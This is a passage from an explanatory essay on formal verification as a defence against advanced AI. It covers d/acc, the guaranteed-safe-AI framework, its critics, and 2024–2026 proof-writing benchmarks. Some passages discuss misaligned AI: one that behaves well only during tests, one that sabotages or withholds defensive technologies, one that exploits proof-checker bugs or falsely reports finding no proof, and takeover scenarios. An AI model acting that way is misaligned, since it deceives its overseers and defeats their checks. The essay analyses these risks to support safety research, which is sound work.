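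The scheme would leave consumer devices alone, which is one reason Buterin aimed to cut available computing power by 90% to 99% rather than entirely. He thought even this 10- to 100-fold reduction could decide whether people win a fast-moving contest with a runaway AI. But only new hardware would contain the signing chip, so machines already in data centres would keep running. If superintelligence is five years away, governments would have to agree on the scheme and manufacturers would have to fit the chips long before the critical moment. Someone would also have to recognize that moment, and a pause called too early could make people unwilling to accept another.

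### What the extra time is for

Buterin called both measures "temporary stopgaps", reasoning that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. They are meant to allow time to build more stable protection. He linked the domains of d/acc to the ways in which an AI might take over, with cyber defence against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague, and info defence against mass persuasion. Verification is therefore one of the protections that need this extra time, and it deals directly only with hacking.

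A year or two may not be enough to verify much software. If 5,000 formal-methods experts, more than the 2006 estimate allowed for, worked for two years at the seL4 team's pace, they would verify fewer than seven million lines of code, less than one large operating system. Buterin argued that a year of wartime effort can be worth a hundred years of complacency, but even that effort would need AI to write most of the proofs.

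The soft pause would make this harder because, without exemptions, it would also take computing power from defenders, who would need a lot of it to search for proofs. The remaining 1% to 10% might be enough for the most critical programs, if defenders could get it. It would be better to finish as much of the proof work as possible before any pause. Liability could help by giving owners a reason to act before a disaster.

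### Whether defence can catch up

In 2023 Buterin observed that one version of civilization's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. His examples were smog and the damaged ozone layer, and he stressed that people had to work to fix them. But people survived smog for decades while they worked on it. Buterin himself wrote that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors to build the next version.

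In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, kills nearly everyone by 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if an AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI can fit buildings with air filters and sensors. For software, he expected openly available AI agents to find bugs or verify code before its release, though an attacker who had such an agent first would find many bugs. He also thought that defences need not be perfect, because a good chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking.

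Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defence and that a single dominant AI is dangerous. But he doubted that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist, because the leading companies might all build misaligned systems, or the leader might absorb or outcompete its rivals. He thought even a six-month lead was probably too big to overcome. Hardened systems would not be enough either, since France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots. The commenter Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

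Buterin had told 80,000 Hours that much depends on how AI capabilities grow. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a system that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If the percentage growth rate rises as systems improve, the lead widens. For example, if capability x grows at a rate of x², then x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t). A leader that starts at 1.1 and a rival that starts at 1 reach 110 and 10 by time 0.9, so the leader goes from 1.1 times the rival's capability to 11 times. In that case, defences built with the second-best AI could become obsolete within months.

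Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He had not yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing a general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid, governments had not stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in early defences. These examples count against any plan that expects a first disaster to persuade the world to prepare, but less against measures that give people a financial reason to prepare beforehand, as liability for hijacked equipment is meant to do.

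Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised another problem in Kokotajlo's thread. In *AI 2027* the defensive technologies would come from AI systems, and misaligned systems could withhold important ones or supply bad versions. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of promising defences, so that an important idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would struggle to tell sabotage from an honest difference in priorities.

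Formal verification is less vulnerable to this problem than most of d/acc. People would have to test a vaccine designed by a hostile AI at length and might still miss a hidden flaw, but a proof checker can reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that a superintelligence could still write proofs that exploit bugs in the checker, or tools whose real effect people would predictably misunderstand. Independent checkers offer some protection against the bugs but don't prevent the misunderstanding. A hostile AI could also report that it had found no proof, and people would have trouble telling whether it had looked.

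## The 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over modelling the physical world

A proof checker can verify a program from a hostile AI because the program and its specification are both mathematical objects. An epidemic is not a mathematical object, so before anybody can prove that an AI system will not cause one, somebody has to describe mathematically how the system's actions might make people ill. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls such a description a world model and makes it one of the three parts of a general framework for AI safety.

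The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn that advanced AI could threaten humanity. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford University, led the drafting. Several of the authors already had their own safety plans, and the framework describes what those plans have in common.

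### The limits of testing

AI companies mostly rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that a deceptive AI could recognize tests and behave well only during them.

Even a long, honest test supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, that is only weak evidence that it fails less than once in a million miles, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the same test. Inferring a failure rate from the test also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to robot cars.

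Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Proponents want AI developers to provide a similar calculation of risk, based on assumptions that regulators can examine and challenge.

### World model, specification and verifier

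The world model takes the present state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set holds one distribution, the model gives definite odds, as for a die. If it holds several, the exact odds are unknown, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list what people might do without predicting what they will do, because a readable and accurate model of a person would itself amount to AGI. This approach is sound but can be restrictive. If the model allows that any customer may be a terrorist, the verifier will approve nothing that a terrorist could misuse.

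The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in a given world model. The number might be the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the number falls within a permitted range. Ideally, public deliberation would settle how much risk to permit.

The verifier can check an AI's outputs without anybody understanding how the AI works. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected people to replace neural networks with readable code, but under the framework a network can keep running as long as its outputs pass the check. Dalrymple's original plan for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme called such a checking system a gatekeeper.

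The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the grades.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: a simplified model with a proof that it is faithful to the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
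| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automated search for failures that also uses the system's internal states | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Only verifiers of grade 8 or higher provide strong guarantees. At grade 8, testers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered. A formal proof that failure is impossible belongs to grade 9, with an upper limit of zero on the probability of failure. A developer can mix grades, for example by using a rigorous model of the system's sensors and a loose one of society. But a high verifier grade can't make up for a poor world model, because even a flawless proof about a trained simulator guarantees safety only inside the simulator.

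### From a proof to a probability of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the world model. Suppose an AI acts for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The model is then right throughout with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the verifier has proved that the AI is safe in the model, the AI is safe in reality with at least this probability. Sometimes the verifier can only show that the probability of harm within the model is at most δ. Adding the chance that the model is wrong gives

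P(harm) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose δ is zero and the AI acts for 1,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the probability of harm is at most about 0.1%. With the same proof but an ε of one in a thousand, the upper limit rises to about 63%.

People have to estimate ε from experiments and the world model's record of predictions, because no proof can supply it. A capable AI makes that record a poor guide. If the world model wrongly treats a harmful plan as safe, the plan will pass the verifier. An AI that searches a huge number of plans for the most effective one may find these mistakes, even if it isn't trying to deceive anybody. The true error rate could then be far higher than the one measured in ordinary use.

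The framework includes some protection against this. Operators can watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simple backup system. In a self-driving car, the backup would have to bring the car safely to a stop. Operators can also approve the AI for a short period at a time, which keeps n small. Both measures work best against harm that appears quickly, but a virus could spread for weeks before anyone noticed the model had been wrong.

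### Screening DNA orders

One of the paper's examples is a system that screens DNA orders. A DNA synthesizer builds strands from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. Medical researchers need these machines, but someone could also use one to make a dangerous virus.

The specification requires the system to reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. It must also accept sequences that would benefit health, since a machine that refused every order would be safe but useless. Some sequences meet both conditions, because vaccine developers often need pieces of the virus they are working against. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library and declined to co-author the framework paper, raised this difficulty when he challenged readers of Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay to specify safety for a biology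 lab in a way that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and there is a default utility for normal circumstances. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose a sequence goes into a vaccine that makes ten people seriously ill and protects a million. The vaccine does no harm if one utility covers the whole population, but it harms ten people if each person has a separate utility. Somebody has to choose between one utility and many before a verifier can start. Dalrymple and colleagues also call applying their definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

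The world model has to connect the structure of molecules with disease. The laws of physics are not enough, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to infer from data. An AI "bioengineering agent" must then verify, for each DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. That risk depends on what people do with the DNA after delivery, so the model would also have to cover customers' behaviour.

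The paper also describes a much simpler device, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and counts it among the easy early projects. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for how close a match counts. The world model would then only need to cover the machine, and the verifier would have to show that the machine checks every order against the list before making anything. This is realistic, but the guarantee would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list.

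### Guarantees about physical machines

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published an essay arguing that the framework, like Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier work, greatly overstated what formal verification can deliver. His main point was that proofs are about symbols, not the world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to search every state that a part of its onboard computer system could reach. This ruled out bugs in the design but not a defective transistor, and it gave no assurance about the physical process of landing.

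About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to programming and software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson added that no engineered system in use has a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour. No drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash, and no DNA synthesizer with a proof that it cannot make smallpox. He argued that such proofs would be worth a lot of money even without any threat from AI, so examples should already exist if they were practical.

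A commenter cited ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had formally verified in 2015. Their proof concerns moving aircraft, but it covers only part of the problem and assumes that the planes follow the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. Engineers can therefore prove things about physical systems, but only if somebody vouches for the physical assumptions. Such a proof is more valuable when those assumptions are fewer and better tested.

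Omohundro answered that engineers already have such assumptions for bridges. They have equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they know where their models apply. Somebody could write these rules in Lean, and a proof could then certify that a design follows them, so nobody would have to trust the designer. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said that people would need proofs covering every attack available to a specified class of adversaries.

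Bridges show that models can be very good when a structure only has to withstand natural forces. But the case for guaranteed safe AI depends heavily on how models handle opponents who look for weaknesses, and the bridge record contains little evidence about that.

### Threats too complex to model

Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are also among the hardest to model. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of 2 billion atoms, which they had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as that one, simulating a body for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation as the Illinois simulation.

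Even a perfect model would need data on the body's present state. In 2024 scientists at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1,400 terabytes. A complete brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a complete map was unlikely within the next few decades. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of initial conditions only in a footnote, where they recommend cautious inference from data.

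Misinformation may be even harder to model. Nobody modelling a chatbot's answer can know whether it will end up in a private email or a political speech, and a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

Dickson's argument assumes that proving things about a physical system requires simulating it, but Omohundro pointed out that simulation is only one method. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, the spring has stiffness k and there is no friction, the equation of motion is m·x″ = −k·x. The total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² is constant, which proves without any simulation that the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. A commenter replied that such simplifications are very unlikely for complex systems built from neural networks. They are also very unlikely for the human body, because it was not designed, as an engineered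 system can be, from parts whose behaviour is easy to bound.

Omohundro also said that physicists already have laws that accurately describe everything in ordinary human experience. Commenters argued about whether this is true, but the answer makes little difference to the dispute, because even if the laws are complete, nobody can calculate what they imply for a living person. One commenter doubted that anybody could use the laws to predict how water freezes under pressure without having seen it happen.

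Dalrymple and colleagues expected the complexity objection and answered it in their paper. They point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. That is true if the uncertainty estimate is accurate, but for a new virus an accurate estimate may be so wide that the verifier can approve almost nothing.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out the complicated plans that a catastrophe would require, then accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, and may be able to improve it by trial and error, while a verifier has to know enough to rule out every harmful plan. The AI's knowledge may also be encoded in a network that nobody can interpret, and may not exist until the dangerous AI does.

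They also answer that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that the result should be called a guarantee.

Another commenter objected that the framework accepts any sound limit on the probability of harm, and that Dickson was wrong to describe it as demanding a failure rate of zero. Dickson replied that protection against the most important threats must be close to certain, because a single failure could be catastrophic and adversaries would keep trying. DNA screening supports his argument. If it misses 1% of dangerous sequences, an attacker who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, provided that the misses are independent. A limit of 1% could still be very useful where nobody is trying to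 cause the failure.

Omohundro's own proposal for DNA synthesis uses a provable contract, as in the 2023 paper, that would let the synthesizer make only sequences signed by a government database or a regulatory committee. Proving that a machine checks signatures is far easier than proving that a molecule is harmless. The proposal avoids Dickson's complexity objection because it doesn't require a proof of what a virus will do. Biologists would still have to judge the sequences and could make mistakes, and researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new.

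### Building the models in time

Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped that AI would soon do most of the hard work. Dickson accepts that AI will help people prove theorems, but thinks modelling and specification are the larger obstacles. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and the models are still far from good enough. He argues that AGI would only match human experts, so help on the necessary scale would have to come from superintelligence, by which time it would be too late.

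The strength of this argument depends on what holds a field back. Mechanical engineers have already written down most of what a formal model needs, so a large supply of AI labour could make a big difference there. But toxicology lacks experimental results, and even a million AI experts would have to wait for cells to grow.

Goldhaber and Omohundro want people to start work on the models before the AI tools arrive. They expect these tools to produce in an afternoon a verified control system that would take a software team a year, so they recommend putting less effort into building systems and more into preparing what the tools will need. Their 14 projects include a formal model of mechanical engineering, a library of reusable safety specifications, and translation between proof languages so that a theorem in Lean can be used in Dafny. They also expect governments to demand secure infrastructure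 only after an AI-powered attack has done serious damage, and they want detailed plans ready by then.

Their hopeful scenario is already behind schedule. It begins in 2025, when groups adapt an open AI model to write verified software, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". In 2026 Tegmark and his colleagues were still asking for help to verify one messaging app.

Dickson's remaining objection is that it is hard for other people to confirm that a proof applies to a particular physical machine. Anybody can check a mathematical proof, but the buyer of a DNA synthesizer also has to know that the machine matches the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. That would take continuous and intrusive inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which could create security risks. Dalrymple and colleagues claimed that proof certificates would help rival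 countries cooperate with little trust, and compared them with the checks that made nuclear treaties possible. But those treaties depend on inspections, so the comparison supports Dickson's objection more than their claim.

### Neural networks and the moved problem

Hatfield-Dodds set out his objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking only for himself. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. His testing library, Hypothesis, has about a million users and runs programs on random inputs to check whether they have the properties they should.

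He argues that nobody can usefully verify a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can handle. Tools can simplify the task by treating the weights as exact real numbers, but he considers conclusions from such proofs irrelevant because computers round their results. Rounding also means that the order of addition can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, and to 1 if it subtracts 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ before adding 1. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay thought that an adversary who controlled the order of addition in a large model could strongly influence its behaviour.

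Omohundro suggested working with ranges instead of exact values. If x lies between 0 and 1, a simple range calculation puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Such overestimates can grow from one layer of a network to the next. If each of 80 layers doubled the error, the final range would be about 10²⁴ times too wide. Better methods track how the values depend on each other, but they quickly come to need a very large amount of computation.

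Under Omohundro's proposal, as in the 2023 paper, an AI would have to supply a program and a proof before it could act in a dangerous setting. He does not propose to verify large networks themselves. The commenter thought this approach would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if people applied it to every potentially dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He does not expect ordinary software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will still have to deal with some risky uses of neural networks.

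*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some cases contain more information than a given proof system can handle, however much computing power is available. Like the earlier objection based on Turing's result, this limit matters little to people who can choose to build systems that a verifier can certify.

The framework as a whole does not depend on proofs about a network's weights, because the verifier can check what the network proposes. Hatfield-Dodds's second and more damaging objection is to this approach. He argues that a world model only replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

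Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking whether a chess move is legal is far easier than understanding the program that chose it, because the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays well. Checking against rules works wherever people know them, as in software and much of engineering, but nobody knows the full rules of human biology. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

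Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to develop verified software tools, as long as nobody treats this as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks that if developers build only tools and no independent agents, somebody will soon turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and carrying out the answer. Verifying the tool's code does nothing to make that agent's choices safe.

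### A lock as a test case

One of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that it would fail. He wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a public, formally verified design that allows at least 1,000 different keys, and at least three locks that match it. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one.

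A lock is among the easiest physical systems to verify because it has few parts, and people can design them to suit the proof. Omohundro suggested separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that somebody probing the lock would learn nothing about the right key. But it is still hard to specify what counts as picking the lock. Readers asked whether that would include using an electronic key that adjusts its own shape, or a robot arm that takes the real key from its owner's pocket.

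Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The lack of projects is weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since perhaps nobody with the right skills tried, but it is better evidence that progress from verified software to verified machines will not happen by itself.

### Which objections apply to software

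Most of Dickson's argument does not apply to software, and he says people should keep verifying the code that runs power plants and water treatment. A program's starting state consists of bits that anybody can read, so it does not have to be inferred from measurements such as brain scans. The world model can also be small. In the framework's example of translating old C code into the safer language Rust, it covers only which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. AI can help most where writing proofs is most of the work, as it often is for software. Omohundro similarly says that effective methods exist for software, operating systems and chips, but that AI and society are more difficult.

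The objection that proofs are about symbols also applies to software, because a proof about a program assumes that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, shows how that assumption can fail. An attacker who repeatedly reads the same row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows and use this to extract cryptographic keys. Even a program with a perfect proof would be vulnerable, because the proof assumes that memory keeps what the program stores. The objection has less force for software because engineers can study a memory chip, describe the fault and redesign the chip, which is far more than anybody can do for the human body.

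Dickson's worry about matching proofs to machines depends on where the software runs. With proof-carrying code, the recipient runs the program that the proof describes, but someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot easily tell which program is answering.

One of the replies to Dickson identified an important limit on verification as a defence. A programmer can prove that a database has certain security properties, but a proof that a program will never damage anybody else's database would have to cover every unknown flaw in every system the program might contact. Verification can therefore do much more to protect a computer from a hostile AI than to certify that an AI is harmless to the rest of the internet.

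Specifications for AI agents are also hard to write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the result usually has the right form but often the wrong meaning, so a verifier could give false assurance. The survey also describes an experiment in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete tasks safely.

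Verifying the systems around an AI is more promising. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave, but listed AI-written code and the measures that contain an AI as candidates for proof. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise predicts that formal verification will secure a large share of vulnerable components without removing every risk. One such component is SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers securely. The 2025 essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* reports that a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI said his survival plan relied heavily on SSH and asked for help making sure it wasn't broken.

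## How well AI systems write proofs and verified code, 2024 to 2026

Tegmark, Omohundro and Buterin all expect AI to make proofs cheap. In June 2024 the evidence for this was modest. DafnyBench is a set of 782 short Dafny programs from which the hints that the verifier needs have been removed. Bursuc and colleagues reported that the best language model could restore them for 68% of the programs. In October 2026 a company reported that AI had written machine-checked proofs for all 1,007 problems in a harder collection, at a little over a dollar per proof. But the programs in both collections are small, and the models did not have to decide what the programs should do.

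### Proposing, checking and trying again

Most AI systems that write proofs work in a loop. A model proposes a proof of a given statement, a checker accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the model uses the error messages to try again. In Lean, these messages include the goals that remain unproved, which show where the proof failed. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) compares the process to a chess game in which the theorem is checkmate, each tactic is a move, and a prover that reaches a dead end goes back and tries a different move.

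Retries can make a large difference. If a model has a 14% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 95% chance in twenty. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that lacks the key idea on its first try will probably lack it on its fifth, but error messages also give later attempts more information. In *AxDafny* (2026), which tested an AI agent that writes verified Dafny programs, models gained between 25% and 33% over 15 rounds.

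The checker is also useful for training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, which requires a way to judge them. For ordinary text, developers often use a second model trained to imitate human judgements, and the first model learns to exploit its mistakes. A proof checker is much harder to fool and takes little compute to run, so developers can score as many attempts as they like without asking an expert. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) recommends using the kernel's proof-checking results as rewards for this reason.

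Suitable problems are scarce. A model learns little from theorems it always proves or never proves, and software theorems take a lot of work to write because each needs a model of a program and a specification. Existing collections written by experts contain only hundreds. AEGIS, a system described in the same paper, generates them automatically. It writes Rust programs for competitive-programming problems, translates them into Lean, proposes specifications, and labels statements with a proof or a refutation that Lean's kernel has checked. The refutations matter because proposed specifications are often false. AEGIS has produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate specifications.

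### From olympiad problems to software

AI provers first became well known in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by proving theorems in Lean, according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026). The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* describes Lean's role as the scaffolding for a game that AI could play. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of models built to write Lean proofs. That year ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved 99.6% of MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems on which the best score had been about 50% in mid-2024. With a separate geometry engine, it also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad.

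By 2026 general-purpose models could do work of this kind. One mathematician and an AI agent formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers, in three weeks and 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier formalization took dozens of contributors more than a year, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026). Leonardo de Moura created Lean and has an interest in its success, and a second formalization may be easier than the first, but the difference is so large that these factors probably don't explain all of it.

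Success in mathematics did not immediately carry over to software. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on vericoding, where the AI writes both the program and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, in Lean, and in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. After removing faulty and unsuitable tasks, they compared the models mainly on about 2,200 to 2,400 tasks in each language, usually with five attempts per task. At least one of the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean.

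Part of the gap comes from the tools. Dafny and Verus give the routine logical steps to an automatic solver, so the model has less to prove. But this adds a large solver to the trusted base, whereas a small kernel checks Lean proofs. The languages where models did best in 2025 therefore offered weaker protection against a hostile author. Verus also requires proofs about machine limits, for example that a number fits in a 64-bit register, which Dafny avoids by using idealized numbers.

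Almost all of these programs were short, usually under 100 lines. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptographic software relies on, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus, even with ten attempts per task.

### Proving, coding and specifying

Headline success rates often combine three tasks: proving a statement about an existing program, writing a program that meets a given specification, and writing the specification itself. *VERINA* (2025) scored code, specifications and proofs separately for 189 problems in Lean. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) did the same for 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Of the ten models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on a single attempt at each problem.

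| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Success, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a description in English | a program that passes the tests | 97.5% |
| Specification | a description in English | a specification in Verus | 57.2% |
| Proof | a correct program and its specification | a proof that Verus accepts | 13.8% |
| All three | a description in English | specification, program and proof | 6.8% |

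In May 2026, a model that could solve almost any of these problems could rarely prove a correct solution correct on its first attempt. The best single model's score on DafnyBench had meanwhile risen to 89%, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that this benchmark only requires local repairs to a proof. The model does not have to fix a specification or navigate a large codebase.

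Even a correct specification can leave out something that users need. *AxDafny* tested its agent on 100 medium-difficulty problems from a programming-contest benchmark, and 52 of its programs passed verification. The researchers then translated these 52 into Python and ran them on the contest's tests. Only six passed. The specifications did not require speed, and 44 programs ran too slowly. The other two used too much memory. Translation into Python slows programs, so the agent's algorithms may have been better than this result suggests.

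### A benchmark solved in 35 hours

Five months after *VeriContest* appeared, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every problem in the collection. They work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier they used. Their version had 1,007 problems, which they turned into 1,325 theorems because some specifications have several parts.

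Their system restates each specification in the company's own notation, translates the specification and the Rust program into Lean, and turns each part of the specification into a theorem. It first tries to prove each theorem with automated tactics. An AI agent then takes over, with three hours and up to 40 official checks. Between checks, the agent can run Lean on scratch copies without limit.

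One problem asks for the digits of a number in reverse. The program repeatedly removes the last digit of the input, cur, and appends it to the result, res. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. The agent's main invariant was that appending the reversed digits of cur to res always gives the same final answer. This is true at the start and each pass preserves it, so when cur reaches 0, res must be that answer. Finding the invariant is the inventive part, and Opus 5.5 did so without having seen the benchmark's own proof. The whole proof took about two minutes, three official checks and 150 lines of Lean.

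Across all 1,325 theorems, the median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. Three agents in parallel finished in about 35 hours and cost $1,792 in total. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check. A second run tried every theorem first with GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, and used Opus 5.5 only for the 179 that Luna failed to prove. This cut the recorded cost to $643.

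This is far higher than 13.8%, but the two figures come from different tests, since GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus and Opus 5.5 had many in Lean. Better models seem to explain much of the gain. Opus 5.5 solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when the company tested it under the benchmark's own Verus rules. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the ten sample theorems in Lean, while most of the newer models proved all ten with the same tools and retries.

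Xie and colleagues also left out programs that use floating-point numbers or complex data structures such as priority queues. If their agent could not verify a problem within 20 minutes, a human expert helped, and they dropped the problem if another 20 minutes was not enough. Every remaining program was therefore correct and had a known proof. In ordinary software, the program may have a bug or the specification may be wrong, and then no proof exists. When a prover has failed for three hours on such software, it is unclear whether the theorem is hard or false.

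The proofs are also about the Lean translation of each program, not the original. Serbanuta and colleagues compared the two on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems and found no differences. This is good evidence that the translations are faithful, but testing cannot prove it, so the translator remains part of the trusted base.

### Writing the specification

Specifications remain the least settled part of verified code. Xie and colleagues had experts review every specification in *VeriContest*, then translated most of them into programs that could be run against deliberately wrong answers. Sixty specifications, about 6%, turned out to be incomplete despite the expert review, even though the problems were short and clearly described. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is missing. Its specification didn't rule out other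 negative positions, so −9 and −8 passed as an answer.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding results and found a similar problem. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Models often gave trivial solutions to the weak specifications, much as an empty list satisfies a careless specification for sorting.

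As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification, then having AI write a fast program and prove that the two always give the same result. This works well for sorting or compression. The digit-reversal specification is close to this type, since it describes nearly the same procedure as the program but with numbers of unlimited size. Its proof rules out overflow errors and coding slips, but if the specification's writer had misread the problem, the program could easily contain the same mistake.

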